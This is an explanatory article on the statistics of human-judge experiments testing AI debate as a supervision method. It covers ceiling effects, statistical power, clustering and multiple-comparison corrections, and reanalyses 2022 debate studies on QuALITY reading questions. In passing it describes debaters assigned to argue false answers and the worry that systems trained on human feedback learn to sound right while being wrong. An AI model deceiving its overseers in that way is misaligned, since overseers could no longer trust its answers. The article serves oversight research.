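# Ceiling effects and small samples in human-judge studies of AI debate

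## What a human-judge debate study measures

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two speakers argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either speaker picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described it as a way to train AI systems, in which the speakers would be copies of one system and each would earn a reward for persuading the judge. Since 2022, several research groups have tested the method on human judges, with people or language models as the speakers, and have reported the percentage of judges' decisions that were correct. This percentage can show less when judges already do well, because there is little room for improvement, and when it comes from only a few hundred decisions, because the margin of error is wide. How much either limit matters depends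 on what the percentage counts and what the researchers compare it with.

### Why researchers proposed debate

Developers shape much of an AI system's behaviour by having people rate its output. Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how well that can work. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. A person cannot perform others but can still judge the result, such as getting a robot to do a backflip. In harder tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. Another system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so somebody has to check it. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until they reach a claim that the judge can settle.

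They illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know anything about passports beforehand, and nobody had to list every consideration for and against each place. If both speakers always choose their strongest reply, a single line of argument can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments.

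The mathematical version of debate replaces the judge with a fast, simple procedure H. Alone, H can settle a question q only by computing H(q). With one adviser, who supplies an argument x, it can settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) holds?" These questions make up the class NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. With an opponent, who gives a reply y, the condition becomes "is there an x such that H(q, x, y) holds for every y?" Each further exchange adds another layer to the condition. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is widely thought to be much larger. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, and it assumes speakers who play perfectly and a judge who makes no mistakes.

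Debate with human judges depends on what *AI safety via debate* (2018) calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this claim as something to test and gives reasons it might fail. Judges may cling to a false belief that the liar happens to confirm, or they may not follow the argument. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds two more doubts. The claim might hold only for statements that are easy to fact-check, and people might judge badly when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

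The experiment in the 2018 paper could not measure any of this, because its judge was an image classifier. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit, one arguing for the true label and the other for a false one. With six pixels shown, the honest program won on 88.9% of images, whichever of the nine false labels its opponent picked. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The authors also informally played a version with human judges, using photographs of cats and dogs, and found lying very hard, but they left a proper experiment to others.

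### How a study sets up the test

Researchers want to know whether debate helps people supervise a superhuman system, but they have no such system to test. Irving and colleagues suggested replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The speakers get a source that the judge cannot see, usually a short story. The judge gets a question about the story and two possible answers, one of which the researchers have good reason to think correct. Each speaker argues for a different answer, the judge chooses one, and the researchers check the choice against their answer key. A judgment is one decision by one judge on one question, and judge accuracy is the share of judgments that match the key.

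Studies differ in how much access judges have to the source. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that some early experiments let judges see the story briefly, whereas later ones hid it completely. This matters when comparing results, because a judge who has skimmed the story starts out better informed and has less to learn from the speakers.

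A judge who sees nothing of the source needs some evidence that a liar cannot fake. Irving and colleagues point out that two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals it. The later studies provide this evidence with verified quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments at New York University in which speakers could include short extracts that the software certified as verbatim. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as speakers and had a program mark which of their quotations matched the text. Khan and colleagues note that without such a check, the speaker with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which it was right.

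In the original 2018 proposal, the speakers choose their own answers and may even agree, so nobody has to lie. Most experiments depart greatly from this design because the researchers assign the answers, and one speaker must defend the wrong one. Irving and colleagues recommended this for tests because people may be honest out of habit, and because an honest speaker who beats any liar shows that honesty is the winning strategy. But researchers can only test honest speakers against the liars they recruit or prompt, and a weak liar raises judge accuracy just as a strong honest speaker does. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their own debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

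### Consultancy and the judge alone

An accuracy of 85% in debate means little unless we know how accurate the same judges would be under another protocol. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge hears from one speaker instead of two. Researchers assign this consultant an answer to argue for, and the judge knows that it is wrong in half the cases. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both gave the consultant twice as much space per turn as each debater, so that judges saw about the same amount of argument under either protocol.

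Because the consultant defends the right answer half the time, a judge's accuracy in consultancy is (*a* + *b*)/2, where *a* is accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer and *b* is accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong one. A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% on the honest ones and 0% on the dishonest ones, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. To do better, the judge has to detect dishonest consultants without distrusting too many honest ones, and has no opponent to point out what the consultant omits.

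Michael and colleagues deliberately assigned consultants the wrong answer half the time to model a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a system to produce what human raters approve of. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the system may learn to sound right even when it is wrong. The design makes sense as a model of that danger, but it is a harsh model of ordinary advice, because an assistant that people actually consult would, one hopes, be right more than half the time. Michael and colleagues concede this about systems trained on human feedback. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) called consultancy "likely a weak baseline" because of the 50/50 assignment.

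In the unaided baseline, the judge sees the question and the two answers and chooses without reading any arguments. If debate beats this baseline, the arguments helped judges more than they misled them. If debate beats consultancy, adding an opponent helped judges deal with an adviser who lies half the time. A study can find one of these without the other. Kenton and colleagues, who used language models as judges as well as speakers, found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task they tried. Yet on tasks where the judge had the same information as the speakers, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone.

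When the story is hidden, the unaided baseline is easy to beat because the judge has almost nothing to go on. Khan and colleagues report 88% accuracy for human judges in debate, 78% in consultancy and 60% unaided. Debate therefore improves accuracy by 10 points over consultancy and 28 points over unaided judging. The second comparison is looser, because the researchers measured unaided accuracy in a separate experiment, on 24 other questions. The 10-point gain is more relevant to what the adversarial part of debate contributes, though it might have been smaller with a more honest consultant.

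### The questions

Most of the human-judge evidence comes from one collection of reading-comprehension questions, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). The researchers hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read texts of up to 6,000 words and write multiple-choice questions with four possible answers each. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Many were old science-fiction stories, which suit debate experiments well because a judge is unlikely to know the plot already.

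Pang and colleagues then had other readers check every question in two ways. In the timed check, five people each had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, then five seconds without it to pick an answer. In the untimed check, three or five people read the whole text, answered with no time limit, and said whether the question had a single best answer. The researchers kept a question only if more than half of the labels agreed on one answer and most readers thought the question fair, which left 6,737 of the 7,620 questions. The hard subset is the 3,360 questions that most of the timed readers got wrong.

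A hard question is one that readers can answer with enough time but not in a hurry. A debate study needs roughly this gap between its judge and its debaters. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both kept only the hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Michael and colleagues also dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story would settle, because a debater could end the debate with one well-chosen quotation.

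Two debaters can defend only two answers, so the experimenters reduced the four options to the correct answer and the wrong answer that the untimed readers had named the best distractor. This doubles a guesser's expected score from 25% to 50%. In 91% of debates in the New York University study, judges' opening estimate for either answer lay between 45% and 55%. Khan and colleagues found that unaided judges were right 60% of the time, which suggests that a person can sometimes do a little better than chance from the wording alone.

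### Ceiling and headroom

The ceiling of a task is the highest accuracy a judge could achieve on it, which may be below 100%. Headroom is the difference between that ceiling and the accuracy of the comparison condition.

Suppose a study uses 100 questions with two answers each. The answer key is wrong on four of them, and the story supports both answers equally on another eight. A perfect judge would get the 88 sound questions right, be marked wrong on the four with a wrong key, and guess correctly on about half of the eight ambiguous ones, so the ceiling is 92%. If judges in consultancy score 80%, the headroom is 12 points, and no form of debate can be expected to add more than that. If they score 88%, the headroom is four points, and a difference that small takes many judgments to detect. If the researchers had instead compared debate with unaided judges who score 50%, the headroom would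 have been 42 points.

Both kinds of fault occur in QuALITY. The answer key is a majority vote, and it differs from the answer the question's writer intended in about 4% of questions. To see how well careful readers do, Pang and colleagues gave each of 367 finished questions to three people who had not worked on that text, and took the majority answer. It matched the key 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% of the time on hard questions. The 89% is the score of three people voting on four options, though debate researchers often cite it as the score of one person with full access to the story. Some of the misses were surely readers' mistakes rather than faults in the questions. The debate studies also use a cleaner selection of questions and only two options, which should raise the ceiling. Khan and colleagues therefore treat 89% as a lower bound on the ceiling, and Michael and colleagues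 put the ceiling for their own questions at about 92.5%.

A judge may also get a faulty question right by working out what its writer intended. Michael and colleagues asked judges to pick the answer that the key marked as correct, and they told everyone how the questions had been created. They observe that debates on faulty questions turn into arguments about the writer's intention. A judge who infers that intention well can then beat a ceiling that assumes honest guessing. Even so, the researchers traced 13% of the wrong judgments in their human debates at least partly to a bad question.

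The usable scale in these experiments therefore runs from about 50% to somewhere above 90%. Accuracy can fall below 50% if a liar is persuasive enough, but a protocol that helps has some 40 points to work with at the very most, and far fewer when the comparison is with consultancy. Within so short a range, a few points of doubt about the ceiling change the verdict a good deal. Khan and colleagues use a measure called performance gap recovered, which is the gain over the unaided judge divided by the gain that full access to the text would bring:

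(protocol accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the text − unaided accuracy)

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* calculates, for model judges, how much of the accuracy gap between unaided judges and judges with the text debate closes. The same calculation can be applied to its human judges, who scored 88% with debate and 60% unaided. If people with the text would score 89%, debate closed 28 of 29 percentage points, or 97% of the gap. If they would score 100%, it closed 28 of 40 points, or 70%.

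## How many judgments it takes to detect a gain

Luck affects the scores in a debate study, so the result would be uncertain even if the ceiling were known. If researchers repeated the study with new judges and new questions of the same kind, the accuracies with and without debate would both change a little, and so would the gain. How much the gain might change depends mainly on the number of judgments and on how accurate the judges already are.

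### The margin around a gain

Suppose judges make 200 decisions in debate and get 170 right (85%), then make another 200 in consultancy and get 156 right (78%). The gain is seven points. Each judgment is either right or wrong, so if the true accuracy is p, the variance of one judgment is p(1 − p). The average of n independent judgments has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, and the square root of the total is the standard error of the gain, a measure of how far the observed gain typically falls from the true one:

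SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

In the example, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.78 × 0.22/200) = 0.039, or 3.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gain, so it is 7 ± 7.6 points, or −0.6 to 14.6. The data are compatible with no gain and with a gain of almost 15 points. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not significant at the 5% level. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two protocols were equally accurate, is 0.07.

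Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the same formulas for comparing two language models. He wrote them for models' answers to test questions, but the arithmetic is the same for people's decisions.

Checking by eye whether the error bars of two conditions overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test for a gain. With 300 judgments per condition and the same percentages, the interval for debate would run from 81% to 89% and the interval for consultancy from 73% to 83%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the gain would run from 0.8 to 13.2 points, which excludes zero.

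The formula also becomes unreliable when judgments are few and nearly all correct. If judges get 39 of 40 questions right, it gives an upper limit of 102%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that such approximations suit large benchmarks better than the small test sets many researchers use. With several hundred judgments and accuracies below about 95%, the approximation is good enough for planning.

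### Power and minimum detectable effect

Before running a study, researchers want to know how likely it is to detect a gain that really exists. This probability is the study's power, and the usual target is 80%.

The sample-size formula follows from two requirements. To be significant, the observed gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed gains scatter around the true gain δ, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. So for 80% of studies to clear the threshold, δ has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Putting in the formula for the standard error and solving for the number of judgments in each condition gives:

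n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

If the true accuracies were 78% and 85%, a study would need about 480 judgments per condition to detect the difference reliably. With 200 per condition, it would have a 44% chance of detecting the seven-point gain.

Researchers who cannot collect more judgments can turn the formula round and ask what they are able to detect:

δ = 2.80 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

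The quickest way to solve for the minimum detectable effect, δ, is by trial and error, because p₂ equals p₁ + δ. With 200 judgments per condition and a consultancy accuracy of 78%, δ is about 10.4 percentage points. Halving it takes roughly four times as many judgments, because δ is squared in the formula for n.

Small studies of human judgment are common outside debate too. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 language-processing conference in which people rated the output of computer systems. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer. Card and colleagues then simulated the most common design, three raters and 100 items, using the variation they measured in several large datasets. Under typical conditions, this design lacked adequate power to detect true differences smaller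 than a fifth of the rating scale. The simulated ratings were graded rather than right-or-wrong decisions, so the threshold does not apply directly to debate.

### Starting from 60% and starting from 88%

According to the formula, a gain of a given size takes fewer judgments to detect when the baseline is high. Detecting a rise from 60% to 63% takes about 4,100 judgments per condition, while a rise from 88% to 91% takes about 1,600.

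Proportions near 100% vary less from sample to sample. When judges are right 60% of the time, the variance of one judgment is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At 88%, it is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.106, less than half as much. In batches of 100 judgments, measured accuracy would typically differ from true accuracy by 4.9 percentage points when true accuracy is 60%, and by 3.2 when it is 88%.

A study with accurate judges is at a disadvantage because a three-point gain is much harder to achieve. Suppose the ceiling is 92.5%, as Michael and colleagues estimated. Three points is less than a tenth of the headroom for judges who start at 60%, but two-thirds of it for judges who start at 88%. A fairer comparison gives the two studies protocols that close the same share of the headroom, such as half. Starting from 60%, such a protocol raises accuracy by 16.25 points, which takes about 130 judgments per condition to detect.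 Starting from 88%, it raises accuracy by 2.25 points, which takes about 3,000 judgments per condition.

The second figure depends heavily on the ceiling. The table gives the number of judgments needed per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a protocol that closes half the headroom. The ceilings range from the 89% from Pang and colleagues to the value that would apply if no question were faulty.

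| Ceiling | Starting from 60% | Starting from 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | about 160 | about 65,000 |
| 92.5% | about 130 | about 3,000 |
| 100% | about 80 | about 350 |

The choice of ceiling determines whether the experiment is feasible when judges start at 88%, but it hardly matters when they start at 60%.

If a perfect debate protocol raised judges' accuracy from 88% to a ceiling of 92.5%, a study would need about 680 judgments per condition to detect the gain with 80% power. With 200 per condition, the minimum detectable effect is 7.6 points, and the study would detect this 4.5-point gain only a third of the time. A null result from such a study therefore provides very little evidence about whether debate helps. To argue that the effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every gain large enough to matter.

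### Judgments that share a judge or a question

All these figures assume that the judgments are independent. In practice, one judge makes many decisions, several judges see the same question, and several questions concern the same story. A careful judge can therefore raise many scores, and a confusing question can lower many. Because of this clustering, 400 judgments usually contain less information than 400 independent ones would.

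If every cluster contains m judgments, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the correlation between two judgments from the same cluster. If it is zero, clustering doesn't reduce the effective sample size, and if it is one, each cluster counts as a single observation. Even a small ICC can widen the margin of error substantially when each judge decides many cases. For example, if 20 judges make 20 decisions each and the ICC is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 400 judgments are then worth about 205 independent ones, and the margin of error is 40% wider than the simple formula gives.

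The ICC for questions depends on how much they differ in difficulty. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, so differences between questions account for a third of the variance and the ICC is 1/3. With four judgments on each of 100 questions, the design effect would be 2, and the 400 judgments would give as much information as 200 independent ones. If accuracy ranges only from 70% to 100% across questions, the ICC drops to about 0.06, and the same 400 judgments give as much information as about 340 independent ones. Researchers with a fixed number of judgments still do best to spread them over as many questions as possible.

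In real data, the correction ranges from trivial to very large. Miller computed clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models on three public tests. They were 1.10 times the simple ones on reading questions from English exams, 1.88 times on mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 times on another reading test, where many questions share a passage. Since the required sample grows with the square of the standard error, the last test would need about nine times as many questions as the simple formula implies. These figures come from language models, and human judges may well vary in other ways.

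A debate study often groups its judgments by judge, question and story at once, so no single m describes the clusters. A mixed-effects model can handle this by giving each judge or question its own random shift above or below the average and estimating how large those shifts tend to be. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows how such a model generalises Miller's clustered formula. It also notes that the model estimates one typical amount of variation for all clusters, which may fit badly if some passages have nearly interchangeable questions and others do not.

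Clustering can also work in a researcher's favour. If the same questions appear in both debate and consultancy, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the effect disappears when the researchers subtract one from the other. The standard error of the gain becomes:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two conditions' scores on the same question. If the earlier study, with 85% in debate and 78% in consultancy, used the same 200 questions in both conditions, with one judgment per question in each condition and r = 0.3, the standard error of the gain would fall from 3.9 to 3.2 points. The interval for the gain would then run from 0.6 to 13.4 points, so the gain would become significant without any extra judgments.

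Pairing can help far more in comparisons between language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which pairing made such comparisons several times more powerful. Human judgments probably gain less, because they are noisier. In an example from Card and colleagues, two classifiers differ by two points in accuracy on 500 shared items. The study has about 25% power if the classifiers are both right or both wrong on 90% of the items, and enough power if that figure is 97.5%. Two people who are each right 80% of the time, independently, will both be right or both be wrong on only 68% of items. Agreement may also be lower because some questions are hard in debate but easy in consultancy, for example when the consultant is defending the right answer.

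A judge cannot usefully answer the same question twice, so pairing by question requires different judges for the debate and the consultancy on each question. Differences between judges then affect the comparison unless each judge also works under both protocols, on different questions. If some judges see only debates and others only consultancies, the full design effect for judges applies to the gain.

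### Several tests in one study

At the 5% level, a test of an effect that does not exist has a one-in-twenty chance of being significant. Four such independent tests have a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% chance of producing at least one false positive, and twenty have a 64% chance. Researchers rarely run only one test in a debate study, since they can compare debate with consultancy and with unaided judges, vary its length, and let judges ask questions.

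The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests. With four tests, each p-value has to fall below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The Holm correction starts from the same threshold but relaxes it each time a result passes. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/4. If it passes, they compare the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2, then 0.05. They stop at the first failure and count that result and all the remaining ones as not significant.

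Here is how the two corrections treat an invented study in which all four results would pass an ordinary test:

| Comparison | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate against unaided judges | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | Under both |
| Debate against consultancy | 0.014 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | Under Holm only |
| Interactive against static debate | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | Under neither |
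| Long against short debate | 0.040 | 0.0125 | Not reached | Under neither |

The last p-value is below its threshold of 0.05, but the procedure had already stopped one step earlier. Some papers report adjusted p-values instead of changing the thresholds. Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by four. Holm multiplies the smallest by four, the next by three and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. For this study the Holm values are 0.016, 0.042, 0.06 and 0.06, which readers can compare with 0.05 as usual.

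Holm's looser thresholds give the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's. Suppose k of the tested effects do not exist. When the procedure reaches the first of these, all k are still to be tested, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that at least one of the k p-values falls below 0.05/k by luck is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%. This holds however the tests are related to one another. Because Holm also never detects fewer effects than Bonferroni, there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for a plain list of tests.

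Both corrections can be stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as they do when a study compares several forms of debate with the same consultancy judgments. Arawjo makes this point about evaluations in which every comparison uses the same items. The FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), describes resampling methods that gain power by accounting for such overlap, though they usually need large samples.

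### Which tests belong together

Neither correction specifies how many tests to count. The invented study's debate-against-consultancy result is significant under Holm in a set of four tests but would not be in a set of ten. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* treats this as a serious flaw, because whether one result is significant depends on whether the researchers also tested something else.

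*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm or a similar correction for multiple comparisons to every pair of models in an evaluation, so that nobody can report only the flattering pairs. The epidemiologists Sjölander and Vansteelandt instead recommended no formal correction, leaving readers to allow for the number of tests informally. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that neither rule works everywhere. In their view, informal judgment is defensible when a study has one focused question, tests a few closely related hypotheses and reports every analysis with equal emphasis. They think omitting a formal correction is likely to mislead in a broad search through many weak possibilities.

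Greenland and Hofman also criticize the Bonferroni correction, arguing that it makes sense only when real effects are very unlikely and false positives do far more harm than missed effects. In debate research, a false positive could lead a developer to rely on a supervision method that doesn't work. It isn't obvious that this is far worse than missing a real effect, which could lead researchers to drop a method that works.

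The drug regulator's more practical approach is to have a company name one primary outcome in advance. If the trial's success depends only on that outcome, the test of it needs no correction for the other outcomes. Secondary results need a correction if they might support further claims. Exploratory results don't, but only because nobody should draw firm conclusions from them.

In a debate study, then, researchers who announce beforehand that they will compare debate with consultancy can test that comparison at 5%, however many other analyses they run. This is reasonable because the other analyses do not change the 5% chance of a false positive on the announced comparison. Correcting for four tests with Bonferroni would require about 42% more judgments to keep the same power, which would penalise researchers for examining their data thoroughly. But this reasoning holds only if the researchers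 chose the comparison before seeing the results. If a paper calls a comparison primary but there is no dated plan to confirm it, readers cannot tell whether the researchers chose it before or after they saw which result was strongest.

A study that counts as a success if debate beats either consultancy or unaided judging has two chances to succeed by luck, so it needs a correction for multiple comparisons. If the claim is that debate beats both, each test can keep a 5% significance threshold, because one lucky result is not enough. But requiring both results lowers the study's power. According to the FDA guidance, two independent tests with 80% power each have only a 64% chance of both succeeding.

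### Misreading significance

To show that debate helps expert judges more than novices, researchers have to test the difference between the two groups' gains directly. Suppose debate beats consultancy by eight points among experts and by four points among novices, each with a standard error of 3.5 points. The first gain is significant (p = 0.02) and the second is not (p = 0.25), but the gains differ by only four points, and the standard error of that difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 14 points, so the data offer almost no evidence that the groups differ.

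Detecting a difference between two gains takes four times as many judgments as detecting a single gain of the same size. Each gain has its own sampling error, so the difference between two equally precise gains has twice the variance of either. The test therefore needs twice as many judgments in each condition, and it has four conditions instead of two. Because of this sampling error, when one study finds a significant gain and another does not, their results may still be compatible, especially if the second study was smaller.

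Small studies can also exaggerate a gain when they detect one. Suppose debate really raises accuracy from 88% to 90.25%, and a study collects 200 judgments per condition. If its judges get 176 right in consultancy, they have to get 188 right in debate before the interval for the gain excludes zero. That would be a gain of six points, nearly three times the true gain, and an accuracy of 94% in debate, above the assumed ceiling of 92.5%. About one in nine such studies would reach significance, and nearly all of those would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

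Card and colleagues consider two classifiers that differ by two points. With 500 items and 25% power, significant results overstate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items and almost 80% power, the factor is 1.1. When power is very low, some significant results are even in the wrong direction. So a large gain from a small study, with an interval that only just excludes zero, is reasonable evidence that some gain exists but a poor guide to its size.

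A useful power calculation takes its effect size from a source other than the study's own observed gain, such as an earlier study or the headroom that the questions leave. Power calculated from the observed gain only restates the p-value, as Card and colleagues explain. A result right at the 5% threshold will always appear to have had about 50% power, whatever the true effect.

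## The 2022 studies of one-turn and two-turn debate that found no gain

In 2022, a group based mainly at New York University tested debate twice on QuALITY questions. The first study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), gave judges one written argument for each answer. The second, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), came a few months later and added a written reply to each argument. Neither study found that the arguments made judges more accurate. The first collected thousands of judgments in each condition and the second apparently only a few hundred, so the first null result is much stronger evidence than the second.

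### One argument for each answer

For the one-turn study, the researchers hired 14 experienced writers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Each writer read a story and defended one of two answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. When a judge picked a writer's answer, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Every wrong answer was tempting, in that most of QuALITY's timed readers had chosen it, most of the untimed readers had named it the best distractor, or both.

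The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had access to the whole story for 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to choose an answer. They could not abstain, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

In the first condition, judges had only the story. In the second, they also had the quotations that the two writers had chosen, and could click on one to see it in context. The third added the writers' arguments. Judges rotated through all three conditions but never saw the same question twice, and three judges answered each question in each condition. The released data cover 1,472 questions, or about 4,400 judgments per condition. The researchers withheld some stories, so the full experiment was probably somewhat larger.

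Parrish and colleagues show overall accuracy only in a chart, but they print percentages for three groups of questions:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

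In every group, judges were most accurate when they had the quotations but not the arguments. About half of the questions are in the first row. No matter how the rest are split between the other two rows, overall accuracy must have been about 65–69% with the story alone, 73–74% with quotations added, and 70–71% with both quotations and arguments added.

### How much of a gain the one-turn result allows

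The paper gives no test or confidence interval for this comparison, but its counts are enough to calculate an interval. If the second half of the questions divides evenly, adding arguments to the quotations appears to have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 4.5).

That interval treats the judgments as independent, although each worker made about 70 of them and three workers judged each question. Doubling the standard error (a design effect of four) is a generous correction, because the same workers and questions appear in every condition, so much of the shared variation cancels when conditions are compared. Even with that correction and the division of questions most favourable to debate, the upper limit is a gain of about 1.5 points.

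If the ceiling was between 89% and 92.5%, as discussed earlier, judges who had the quotations scored 15 to 20 points below it and had plenty of room to improve. The study also included easy questions to check that workers were paying attention. The typical worker got 88.9% of those right, so carelessness alone would not explain scores near 73%. Closing even a quarter of the gap would have raised accuracy by four or five points, and the data exclude a gain that large, so the study rules out a useful gain from adding arguments to quotations in this form of debate.

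The finding of no gain depends on the comparison. Judges in the condition without arguments still saw quotations chosen by both writers, each trying to win, so that condition was already a kind of debate. Compared with giving judges only the story, adding both quotations and arguments raised accuracy by about 3.4 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 5.3. (If the standard error were doubled, the interval would include zero.) Adding the quotations alone raised accuracy more, by about six points. The paper's title is therefore accurate about the arguments, but judges probably did benefit from evidence that two opponents had selected.

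In *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), Bowman, a co-author of both studies, called the finding a "very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. He thought it should change few people's minds because the version they tested was so constrained. The small sampling error is consistent with his view, because the study precisely measured the effect of one short pair of arguments, and longer debates could work differently.

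### Counter-arguments and the option to abstain

In the one-turn study, neither writer responded to the other. Parrish and colleagues suggested this might be why some judges found the arguments more misleading than helpful, since a debate may depend on each side exposing the other's weak points. For the follow-up, they kept the existing arguments and hired new writers to rebut them. The rebuttals could include further quotations.

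They also changed the judges, hiring 32 through Upwork, running a pilot, and keeping the 16 who did best after seeing the story. Each judge made two decisions per question, one after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each. Judges in the comparison condition saw the quotations but no arguments. The second study had no story-only condition because the first had already shown that quotations help.

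Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. At first, abstaining earned 15 cents, while a fully confident answer earned 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong. These payments favoured abstaining when less than 60% sure. Because judges were more confident than expected, the researchers changed the payments in a second round to favour abstaining when less than 75% sure.

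Parrish and colleagues report percentages but not the number of questions or judgments. Each percentage has to correspond to a whole number of judgments, which limits the possible totals. For example, only certain totals allow judges to be wrong 17.1% of the time on their first decision and 17.5% on their second, over the same questions. In the first round, the smallest totals that fit all the figures are 286 judgments without arguments and 309 with them. In the second, they are 270 and 218. Larger totals are possible and would make the intervals below narrower.

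| Round and decision | Quotations only: right / wrong / abstained | With arguments: right / wrong / abstained | Accuracy when judges answered | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% round, first | 74.8 / 17.1 / 8.0 | 72.8 / 20.4 / 6.8 | 81.4% and 78.1% | −3.2 (−9.9 to 3.5) |
| 60% round, second | 74.8 / 17.5 / 7.7 | 72.2 / 20.7 / 7.1 | 81.1% and 77.7% | −3.4 (−10.1 to 3.4) |
| 75% round, first | 63.3 / 13.7 / 23.0 | 60.6 / 13.3 / 26.1 | 82.2% and 82.0% | −0.2 (−8.1 to 7.7) |
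| 75% round, second | 66.7 / 13.7 / 19.6 | 64.7 / 13.3 / 22.0 | 82.9% and 82.9% | 0.0 (−7.6 to 7.5) |

The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and the smallest possible totals. The researchers themselves used an analysis of variance, which checks whether average accuracy differs between conditions by more than chance. Leaving out abstentions, they found no significant effect of the arguments, the counter-arguments or the payments, and no sign that any of these altered the effect of another. They give no p-values or intervals for those results.

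### How much of a gain the two-turn result allows

These judges started much closer to the ceiling. When they answered without arguments, they were right 81–83% of the time, which leaves between 6 and 11.5 points of headroom. Part of the rise from the first study comes from letting judges skip questions. But judges in the 60% round would still have scored about 79% if they had guessed instead of skipping, so selecting the best judges and giving them more time probably reduced the headroom too. The ceiling is also less certain here, because a judge who skips ambiguous questions could score above 92.5% on the rest.

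With so few judgments, the study had 80% power in the 60% round only for gains of about 8.4 points or more. The researchers could expect to detect a gain only if the arguments closed most of the headroom, or all of it if the ceiling was 89%. In the 75% round, the interval after the counter-arguments extends up to a gain of 7.5 points, so those judgments are compatible with anything from serious harm to a nearly perfect debate protocol.

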